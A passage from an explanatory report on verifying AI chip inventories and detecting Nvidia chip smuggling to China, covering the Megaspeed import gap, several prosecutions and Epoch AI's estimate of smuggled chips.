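Inspectors who picked 39 chips at random from the list would have a 95% chance of choosing at least one that was missing. They might have to visit several data centers to check all 39, and operators must not be able to substitute other chips.

Random checks therefore complement the balance. If the country declares only the 100,000 chips it still has, inspectors will find every chip they ask to see, but the balance will be 8,000 short. If it declares 108,000, the balance will close, but a random check is likely to expose the missing chips. To pass both checks, the country would have to falsify another figure in the balance, such as imports or retirements.

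Baker also applied the formula to the whole world, with the deliberately high assumption that 2.5 billion chips could be used for a violation. Inspectors would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a violation. By comparison, the IAEA checked 25,000 tamper-evident seals in 2019 and 2020, and Baker estimates that its annual inventories cover about 140,000 items. Interruptions to data centers would cost an estimated 0.006% of world output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. Baker acknowledges that these calculations are very rough, and the cost would be higher if inspectors had to stop production at chip plants.

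Baker tentatively concludes that the system would be "highly reliable", with at least five layers of defense against hidden chips. The main evidence is that similar methods worked well in nuclear arms control, but this supports the individual methods better than the complete system, which nobody has tried on chips. The layers may also fail together, because a government that wanted to hide 10,000 chips could pressure plant managers, data center operators and recyclers at the same time, and could refuse inspectors access to a suspicious building.

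## What happened when Megaspeed's imports were compared with its data centers?

Nobody has tried Baker's design on a country's chips, but journalists have drawn up a rough material balance for one company. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, rents out computing power from Nvidia chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centers. Its customers include the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Renting to Alibaba was lawful because US rules at the time allowed Chinese companies to rent such chips outside China.

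In December 2025 Bloomberg compared the chips Megaspeed had imported with the chips that visitors had seen. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) relays the main figures. Customs records show that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. When Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centers, they saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips.

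A balance for Megaspeed should be simpler than one for a country. The company started in 2023, so it had almost no opening stock, and few of its chips would have been old enough to scrap. Bloomberg needed to know what had arrived, what had left and what Megaspeed still held, but it had detailed records only of the arrivals.

### What one import record contained

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reproduces one of these records, which its reporters got from ImportGenius:

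| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | June 27, 2024 |
| Importer | Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd, Klang, Malaysia |
| Exporter | Aivres Systems Inc, San Jose, California |
| HS code | 8471809000 |
| Product | A server model number, then "H800 80G MODULES" |
| Value | $25,416,423 |
| Route | By air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur |

The customs record lists Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, so a search for the parent company's name would have missed the shipment. A reporter who went to the address found a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign. The exporter's name, Aivres, doesn't identify its parent company either. According to WireScreen, a corporate data company, Aivres is the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese firm that the US government put on a restricted list in 2023. Legal experts told the Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it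 is a Californian company.

The HS code covers many kinds of computer unit, so only the product description indicates that the servers held AI chips. The description names the H800, which is odd because a Malaysian data center had no obvious reason to prefer that chip. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that the H800 is a reduced version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, until the United States restricted it too in late 2023. Sellers with stock they could no longer send to China may have offered a good price.

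The record as published doesn't give the number of chips. If an eight-chip server cost $300,000, the shipment held about 680 chips, and at $250,000 it held about 810. Other records may have been more precise, since Bloomberg published a total.

The Times and Bloomberg totals differ by roughly $2.6 billion. The Times counted more than 200 shipments, worth nearly $2 billion, to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. Bloomberg used a different vendor, Big Trade Data, and covered Indonesia and a longer period. Goods that arrived in November 2025, after the Times had published, account for about $787 million of the difference, which leaves roughly $1.8 billion. Indonesian imports might explain the rest, but the vendors may also hold different records.

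The timing is also hard to reconcile. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia, which President Trump later scrapped, was due to start. In the Times' data, about $1 billion of hardware arrived in the first three months and roughly another billion over the following nine. A checker with only one of these databases could have misjudged the size of Megaspeed's stock by a factor of two.

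### The counts side by side

Bloomberg returned to the case in November 2026 with new details about what Nvidia had told the US government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarizes them. Together with the earlier reporting, they give these counts:

| Who counted, or was asked | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian and Indonesian customs | Nvidia chips imported from 2023 to November 2025 | About 136,000, more than half of them Blackwell |
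| Malaysian customs | GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, imported in November 2025 | At least 17,544, probably included in the 136,000 |
| Nvidia, for US officials | Chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners | 50,000 too few, according to Bloomberg |
| A US export-control official, September 2024 | Nvidia hardware at a Malaysian data center | Some still in boxes; no number published |
| Nvidia's staff, on visits to data centers | Blackwell chips | A few thousand |
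| Nvidia's staff, at warehouses | Chips in storage | No number published |
| Eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited | Megaspeed hardware on their premises | Two said they had none |

These figures are enough for a cautious estimate of the gap. More than half of 136,000 is at least 68,000 Blackwell chips. The 17,544 that arrived in November may have come after Nvidia's visits, so it is fairer to leave them out. If "a few thousand" means 5,000, then:

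68,000 − 17,544 − 5,000 = about 45,000

Nvidia's staff had therefore not seen about 45,000 of the imported Blackwell chips in the data centers. Mistakes in the customs figures can't easily explain this. Even if the true number of Blackwell imports was 30% lower than recorded, about 30,000 chips would still be unaccounted for. Shipping time isn't a good explanation either, because most of the Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg published.

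The 45,000 chips could have been in storage. One ordinary warehouse could hold them: in eight-chip servers the size of the DGX B300, they would take up about 5,000 cubic meters with packaging, or a quarter of a soccer field stacked three meters high. Megaspeed also had a reason to buy early, because it expected to need permits after May 15. But a company that rents out chips would normally want them running. At the average import price, these chips cost more than $1.5 billion, and they would have been losing value as newer models came out.

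Nvidia's sales figures don't reliably show how many chips there were to look for, because Nvidia sells most data-center chips to distributors and server makers, which resell them, and individual chips are harder to trace once they are inside a server. This may be why its count for US officials was 50,000 chips short. If Nvidia's staff worked from the same incomplete list, they could have found every chip on it without noticing that 50,000 others existed. The shortfall is close to the estimated gap of 45,000 chips in the data centers, but nothing published shows that they are the same chips.

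The answers from the two data-center operators are also ambiguous. The hardware might never have been there, an operator might know its tenant only as Speedmatrix, or Megaspeed might have moved out between Nvidia's visit and Bloomberg's call. The list of sites was also in dispute, because the data centers Nvidia described to Washington didn't match the ones Megaspeed described in public.

None of these counts proves that any chips reached China. Import records don't show what later left the country, and a chip missing from a data center could be in a warehouse, in another tenant's hall or in China. Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers, according to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). US officials told the Times they suspected some chips had gone on to China but had no conclusive evidence.

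To show that, an investigator would need an export filing or waybill for the onward journey, a witness, or a chip in China whose serial number matched one sold to Megaspeed.

### What Nvidia and Megaspeed replied

Nvidia has consistently denied that chips were diverted, but its account of what it checked has changed. In October 2025 it told the Times that staff had visited that week and "found no evidence of diversion." It also said Megaspeed ran "a small commercial cloud." That description is hard to reconcile with Megaspeed being the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, unless most of that hardware wasn't running.

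In mid-November Nvidia told Bloomberg its visits had confirmed that the chips its partners shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be." According to Nvidia, American officials had also answered no when the company asked if it had to stop supplying Megaspeed.

In December, when Bloomberg asked about the missing hardware, an Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official declined to say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing. Nvidia now said it had identified "substantially" all the products and would visit again. That wording could still leave thousands of chips unidentified, since 5% of 136,000 is 6,800. Nvidia later declined to comment on the two operators who said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

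The warehouse inspections may well have found all the chips. Nvidia could have made its case much stronger by publishing a count for each site, or by giving the counts and serial numbers to an outside auditor. Nvidia also had an interest in the result, because it had earned money from the sales and would face questions if the chips had gone to China.

Megaspeed told the Times that it operates "fully in compliance with all applicable laws", including US export controls. After Bloomberg's December article, it denied any part in illegal deliveries and said the article could cause misunderstandings.

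Megaspeed's most useful reply came in November 2026. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance with export controls. The census could supply the closing stock that the comparison lacked. It would be convincing if the firm recorded serial numbers and checked them against the server makers' sales records, because a total alone could include chips that Megaspeed had bought or borrowed since. Even a perfect census would show only where the chips are now. Because Megaspeed is paying for the census, US officials would probably want to repeat some of the counting.

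### Chips that arrived after the sales ban

The customs records show more clearly when chips arrived. Nvidia says it banned sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and that the ban still applies. The Times' trade data showed that deliveries of advanced chips had stopped by late July. But according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. That is enough to fill about 244 of the 72-chip cabinets described earlier.

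Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but that permission seems unlikely to cover $787 million of new chips. A server maker might have delivered machines from an order that predated the ban, or sold from its own stock without asking Nvidia. The ban might also have named Megaspeed but not Speedmatrix. In any of these cases, Nvidia's chips could have kept arriving after it stopped its own sales, as it says it did.

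A dated import record conflicts with the idea that the ban had cut off Megaspeed's supply. No one has to search a warehouse to see this, and it remains true even if all 17,544 chips are in Malaysia. The conflict doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, because a company's internal sales ban isn't an export rule, and the US government had not put Megaspeed on a restricted list as of December 2025.

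### Who owns Megaspeed?

The legality of Megaspeed's purchases depends on who owns the company as well as where the chips are. The Times notes that the purchases would have been illegal if Megaspeed had still been a subsidiary of a Chinese company. Its former parent, 7Road, is a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company whose owners include the central government and several local governments.

Megaspeed changed hands twice in 2023, according to Thairath, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. First, 7Road sold its Singapore business to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. That November, Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who became Megaspeed's chief executive, bought the business from her company through a Singapore shell company. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

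On paper, Megaspeed has a Singaporean owner, and Nvidia says its compliance team found no Chinese shareholders. But the shell company's address is that of an accounting firm, where staff told the Times they didn't know how to reach Tan. A human resources manager at Megaspeed said most of its directors were based in China and seldom visited Singapore.

The source of the money is also unexplained. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, then imported hardware worth about 800 times that much. This makes it important to know who lent or paid the money, but it isn't proof of a hidden owner, because young cloud companies often buy chips with loans or customers' advance payments.

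C4ADS (2026) examined corporate records and concluded that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. This is compatible with Nvidia's finding, since a shareholder register can list a Singaporean while someone else controls the company. C4ADS also cites the $4.6 billion in imports but takes the figure from press reports, so it doesn't confirm Bloomberg's count.

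In a 2024 Mandarin-language presentation to investors, Megaspeed said that the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner stood "in a specific area", without naming it. Investigators found a Chinese company that used the same branding as Megaspeed and advertised jobs working with restricted Nvidia chips near a Shanghai site. The advertisements are suggestive, but they don't show whose chips the staff would use or how those chips got there.

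### Where the investigations stand

The US government was investigating Megaspeed well before either newspaper wrote about it. The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) says the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after "proactive monitoring" of possible chip diversion turned up suspicious activity.

In September 2024 an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security visited a Malaysian data center because of suspicions about how much Megaspeed was buying, according to the Times. Unopened boxes there worried officials, because some companies show inspectors their hardware and then ship it elsewhere. But unopened boxes would also be normal at a data center that had been receiving servers for only three months.

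The rest of the American inquiry went as follows:

- Late 2024: US authorities asked for records related to Megaspeed, as Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, later told lawmakers.
- May 2025: Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Huang Le.
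- After the check: the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The joint statement doesn't give the result of the end-use check. Teter's account comes from EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*. The article also reports that the American and Singaporean investigations were still active in early December 2026 and that nobody had been charged.

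Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate.

Singapore's police are investigating whether Megaspeed broke local laws, but they haven't said which ones. They detained Huang Le for questioning in 2025 and restricted her travel. By December she was out of custody and assisting them.

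Malaysia is now trying to find out how many chips left the country, a figure that Bloomberg's comparison lacked. In December 2025 its trade ministry said there was no clear evidence of violations. In November 2026 the ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that its visits to their data centers were routine (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). It is working with Malaysian customs to find out whether the companies re-exported any chips. On November 19 a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

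The search may be difficult for the period that matters most. Malaysia doesn't require a permit to import AI chips, and it began requiring one to re-export high-performance American chips only in July 2025, after most of the Blackwell chips had arrived. If some of them left in May or June, customs would have no permit applications to check and would have to rely on ordinary export filings, which a smuggler could have falsified.

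The uncertainty has already affected other companies. Bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*), although the industry was also worried about possible new American chip controls.

### Did AI play any part?

The published accounts of the comparison don't mention any use of AI. Reporters searched commercial databases, added up shipments, visited addresses and interviewed people. The Commerce Department hasn't explained what its "proactive monitoring" involved. It may have used software to pick out Megaspeed, but there is no public evidence of this.

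AI could have done some of the work. A language model could have read product descriptions such as "H800 80G MODULES" and sorted thousands of shipments by chip model. Entity resolution could have connected Speedmatrix to Megaspeed and Aivres to Inspur. Anomaly detection would very likely have flagged a new company that had a storefront address and was importing $25 million of servers at a time.

An earlier warning probably would not have changed much. The large shipments began in late June 2024, and an American official was inspecting the boxes by September, so software could have warned officials about three months sooner. Most of the 136,000 chips arrived after that visit. Officials already suspected Megaspeed by then, but they lacked a complete list of its chips and access to every place it might have put them.

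## How much known chip smuggling left a trace in trade data?

Nobody has proved that Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. In several other cases, prosecutors say that smugglers got chips there, and some defendants have admitted it. Those cases can be used to test trade checks, by looking at what the smugglers falsified and whether any record at the time contradicted it.

The test set contains only smugglers who were caught, often through an informant, an audit or an inspection, so it may not be typical of all smuggling. The evidence also varies in strength, since an indictment or a criminal complaint on its own is only an accusation. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, which have produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

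### Chips labeled as adapters

In the best-documented case, which began in Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Their shipping papers misdescribed the goods and the recipients. Prosecutors charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong.

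In the first deal, according to The Wire China, Hao Global paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips. Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November 2024 a courier flew the boards from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. The courier's records therefore contradicted what Hsu had told Lenovo, but Lenovo and the courier had no reason to compare their records.

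Agents found a later batch through a tip, according to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement supporting the charge against Yuan. Its claims about Yuan are still allegations. On May 10, 2025, investigators learned of pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, an undercover agent watched two engineers there cover the Nvidia labels with labels reading "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. One engineer said this was for "export purposes."

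The agents also searched the export filings of the New York shipping company that handled the goods. From March 12 until at least May 13, it had filed declarations for shipments of "adapter group", "adapter module" and "adapter board." It declared that no license was required, left the export-control number blank, and gave the ultimate destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. It listed the exporter as a Colorado company, whose address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of that company.

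The smuggling left a trace in customs data two months before the tip. Software might have flagged it, since freight facilities rarely use adapters themselves and the exporter had no visible business. But many honest filings have a blank control number, because most goods don't need one, and vague descriptions are common too.

A bill of lading from the same week in March, for three pallets of "adapter groups", listed a Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient. If this was one of the shipments filed as going to Toronto, comparing the two documents would have exposed the false destination without a physical inspection.

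The declared value could have been another clue, because Hao Global paid Lenovo $180,000 per baseboard, an implausible price for an adapter. However, the affidavit doesn't give the values in the filings, and a smuggler willing to make up a brand could also declare a false price.

An employee at Yuan's office in Virginia was informing investigators, so they could follow another 85 chips from there, older A100s worth about $663,000. The chips went to a second New Jersey warehouse, where they were labeled "contactor controllers" (a contactor is an electrical switch) and the packing slip listed a German company as the buyer. After agents visited, the paperwork changed, and the chips were now going to Taiwan. The shipment was still described as contactor controllers, but the packing list, invoice and waybills listed "PCIE Modules", which plug into a computer.

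A language model could easily have spotted that conflict. Entity resolution could also have helped, because the earlier packing list used the same Colorado address as the filings for Canada. Both checks would have needed commercial documents that customs offices don't usually receive in full.

Agents stopped this shipment and detained about $30.3 million of equipment from the first warehouse. They started with people who knew where the chips were, and used the trade records to connect the shipments.

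### "Computer components" at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian officers found two similar shipments by inspecting cargo. On June 5, 2026, they found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The shipper had declared them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit stop. The servers were worth 52.9 million ringgit, or about US$13 million.

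On October 15, officers at the same airport found 30 more, worth $12.2 million, described as "electric components." Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers* (2026) reports that customs linked them to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the June one. These are statements by customs officials about open investigations, and no court has tested them.

The descriptions were nearly true, so a customs model that compares the description with the HS code would probably not flag "computer components" filed as computer parts. The records of the country the servers came from would show a conflict if the exporter there had declared them as servers. The price per kilogram might also show one, but only if the declared value was honest.

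Malaysia's 2025 permit rule covers even goods in transit, which gave smugglers a reason to misdescribe servers they might previously have declared correctly. A new rule can therefore make customs data less accurate while making the offense easier to prove.

### Buyers who were not the users

In the Tampa case, the alleged deception was about who was buying the chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) summarizes an indictment alleging that four people bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a real estate transaction, and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two exports between October 2024 and January 2025 allegedly delivered 400 A100s. Law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 separate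 H200s.

Checking a company register could have prompted questions here, because realtors don't normally buy AI chips. But this is an anomaly rather than a discrepancy, since a company may change its business without changing its name. The supplier would normally be best placed to ask about it, but the indictment alleges that this supplier, who owned an electronics company in Alabama, was part of the conspiracy.

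The shipments were also too small to affect national statistics. Four hundred A100s would fill 50 eight-chip servers and cost about $3.1 million, based on the value that agents gave the 85 A100s in the Houston case.

Other smugglers allegedly did ship the goods to an intermediate country, then re-exported them. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, a Californian company owner accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) mentions false paperwork and shipments through third countries, which Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026) identifies as Malaysia and Singapore. EconoTimes describes similar allegations in a Los Angeles case, where the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left because neither country required a license then.

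If a server arrives in Malaysia, the American export filing and the Malaysian import entry match. Only the record of its next flight could reveal a mismatch, and whoever ships the server onward may declare it as something else. Since November 2026, exporters have usually needed a license for both countries, so officials should at least have a named end user to visit.

An indictment filed by prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, on August 24, 2026, names nine people and alleges that 74 of a batch of 130 B300 servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. At eight chips per server, that is 592 chips. If the buyers had declared all 130 servers for use elsewhere, an inspector who visited and counted them would have found at most 56, unless somebody had prepared for the visit.

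### A hair dryer and 2,107 servers

Prosecutors allege preparation for the visit in the largest case, which concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 they unsealed an indictment of Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor. On October 8 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang is still at large, and the company is not a defendant. Sun's plea makes the prosecutors' account more credible, but it doesn't establish what the other two did.

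The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. A Southeast Asian firm, called Company-1 in the indictment, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth went this way between late April and mid-May 2025.

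The customs records for the first two legs could have been accurate about the goods and where they landed. To find the diversion in trade data, a checker would have needed the records of goods leaving Company-1's country and would have had to recognize the servers in them. The servers' weight would have been hard to hide. At roughly $31,000 per chip, $510 million buys about 2,000 eight-chip servers, enough to fill four large cargo aircraft.

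The size of the orders did attract attention inside Super Micro. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

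Those leases show that the defendants feared someone would compare how much equipment Company-1 had received, which customs records could establish, with how much it had room for, which a landlord could have confirmed. A large gap between the two would have been harder to explain than a single suspicious shipment.

In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at non-working replicas of machines that were already in China. On December 18, before a Commerce Department visit, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered the officials' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

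Even a true count of 2,107 servers would have fallen far short of the estimated purchases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, enough to fill 10,000 eight-chip servers. The count may have covered only one of several warehouses, but if it was meant to cover everything, about four-fifths of the purchases were missing.

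The dummies would also have defeated the random checks in Baker's design, which assume that the inspector can recognize a missing chip. If the inspector checks only that a box with the right sticker is in the right place, examining 39 chips is no better than examining one, so the inspector has to run the machine.

### Which record contradicts which lie

| Deception | Cases | Records that may still agree | Where a conflict could appear |
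|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong description | Houston; both Malaysian seizures | Export filing, waybill and import entry, if one person described the goods in all of them | The supplier's invoice, the price per kilogram, or an opened crate |
| False end user | Hao Global's first deal; Tampa | Export filing and waybill | Company registers, the source of the money, or a visit to the supposed user |
| Real stop followed by re-export | Los Angeles; Super Micro | The first country's export filing and the second country's import entry | The second country's outgoing filings and waybills, or the final country's import entries |
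| Fake stock at the declared site | Super Micro | All the shipping records, and the site's inventory | Leases, camera footage, or a test of whether the machines work |

Customs records are most useful for detecting false descriptions and re-exports, provided the checker has records from both ends of the journey. They are nearly useless for detecting fake stock, because the import was genuine and the lie is about what happened afterward.

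The Super Micro case accounts for most of the test set's value. Its $2.5 billion is more than eight times the alleged total in the Lui case and about 100 times the two Malaysian seizures combined. Most of the known smuggling by value therefore involved a real intermediate stop and the use of fake stock, and only a small part depended on a false description that customs software might have caught.

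Some cases also left a money trail. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, and the Tampa defendants allegedly received $3.89 million. A bank might have noticed these payments, but they don't appear in customs records.

### What people have found by searching

Researchers have also searched trade data without waiting for a tip. In its September 2026 study, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average.

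A smaller search by All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found six shipments worth $642,060 to two Chinese companies. On one route, a Vietnamese electronics company sent 24 A100s to Hong Kong in two shipments in July and October 2024. C4ADS, working with The New York Times, found a comparable pattern in 2024. A Vietnamese company was importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips, and it had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing.

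Searches like these work when the record names the chip. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, so it would not have counted an "adapter group" from Houston. Such searches therefore tend to find smugglers who were careless or who didn't expect anyone in Vietnam to object.

A few restricted chips appear in the purchasing records of Chinese buyers. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. Many were included in large orders for other equipment. These contracts are good evidence that buyers in China could get the chips, but they don't show how the chips entered the country.

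National statistics can show a surge in exports without showing where the goods ended up. According to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*, Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. Shipments more than tripled in March alone. Some of those chips may have gone on to China, but companies were also building data centers in Malaysia and stocking up before an expected American permit rule. The export figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

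### How Epoch estimates the total

Judging how much these searches missed requires an estimate of all smuggling, including undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. The estimate covers hardware that physically entered China and excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

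Epoch combined two estimates. One starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch added up the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents, including 141,000 from Super Micro and 111,000 from Megaspeed.

It then adjusted the total for several uncertainties. Between half and all of Super Micro's $2.5 billion of servers may have reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that Epoch counts as missing at Megaspeed. Epoch also assumed that the reports overall were about 80% accurate, and that journalists and authorities had detected about 25% of all diversion. A rough version with middle values is:

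(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000

The 30,000 covers all the other cases. Epoch ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each uncertain value at random, and got a median of 530,000 with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate affects the result of this calculation more than any other value. With the other values unchanged, a rate of 10% gives 1.53 million and a rate of 80% gives about 190,000, a spread that covers nearly all of Epoch's range. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It gives the rate's upper limit as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

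The other estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. Drawing on press investigations and earlier research, it assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each usually selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scaled the result up to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

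Epoch took a weighted average of the two estimates, giving more weight to the first, and got a range narrower than either. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two estimates have independent errors. Five cases appear on both lists, so 290,000 is not a firm minimum.

Earlier estimates were lower, although their ranges overlap with Epoch's. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch's figure for that year is 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the earlier work to 2025 and estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's total is higher partly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were powerful Blackwell models.

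Nvidia denies that Megaspeed's chips were diverted. If Nvidia is right, the alleged cases add up to about 171,000 H100-equivalents instead of 282,000, and the rough calculation above gives 434,000. The Financial Times separately reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China in three months of 2025. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* quotes a statement that there is no evidence Nvidia was involved or knew, but this concerns the company's responsibility, not the number of chips.

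### Fifty shipments against 660,000 chips

C4ADS measured its shipments in dollars and Epoch used H100-equivalents, so comparing them requires a price per H100-equivalent. A reasonable price is $25,000. Epoch lists one case of 10,000 H100s at $250 million, or $25,000 each. The 85 A100s in the Houston case were worth $7,800 each, and Epoch counts an A100 as a little under a third of an H100, which implies almost the same price.

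$13.4 million ÷ $25,000 = 536 H100-equivalents

536 ÷ 660,000 = 0.08%

That is about one chip in 1,200. The table shows how the share changes with the price and with Epoch's range.

| Assumption about price | H100-equivalents in the 50 shipments | Share of 290,000 | Share of 660,000 | Share of 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 each | 536 | 0.18% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| $17,700 each, as in Epoch's figures for Super Micro | 756 | 0.26% | 0.11% | 0.05% |
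| $25,000 each, but shippers declared only a quarter of the value | 2,144 | 0.74% | 0.32% | 0.13% |

The share stays below 1% in every case. Outsiders searching for the names of restricted chips can evidently find only a very small part of the trade, even if Epoch's estimate is several times too high.

The 0.08% figure is not an upper limit on the share of smuggling that trade data can detect, because C4ADS had only the records it could obtain, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. A customs office could also see weights, waybills and the names of freight forwarders, and could follow a suspicious company across many shipments. The New York shipping company's filings, for example, were already in the US government's database. The figure also compares documented shipments with Epoch's estimated total, which depends heavily on a guessed detection rate.

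Customs records of openly declared imports have also contributed to a much larger share of the allegations. Reporters used these records to build the Megaspeed allegation, which accounts for 39% of Epoch's list of alleged cases, and didn't need a false description or a suspicious flight. This is the largest case in the test set that trade data helped identify, but it will prove to be a false alarm if the missing chips turn up in a Malaysian warehouse.

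## How many flags would be false, and who would check them?

Megaspeed may turn out to be a false alarm, and software that screened every shipment would raise many more. The number depends mainly on the base rate, the share of examined cases that are violations. In the Nigerian customs data, 2.24% of import entries were fraudulent. Diverted AI servers probably make up a much smaller share of the electronics that cross borders.

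### Two hundred diversions in a million shipments

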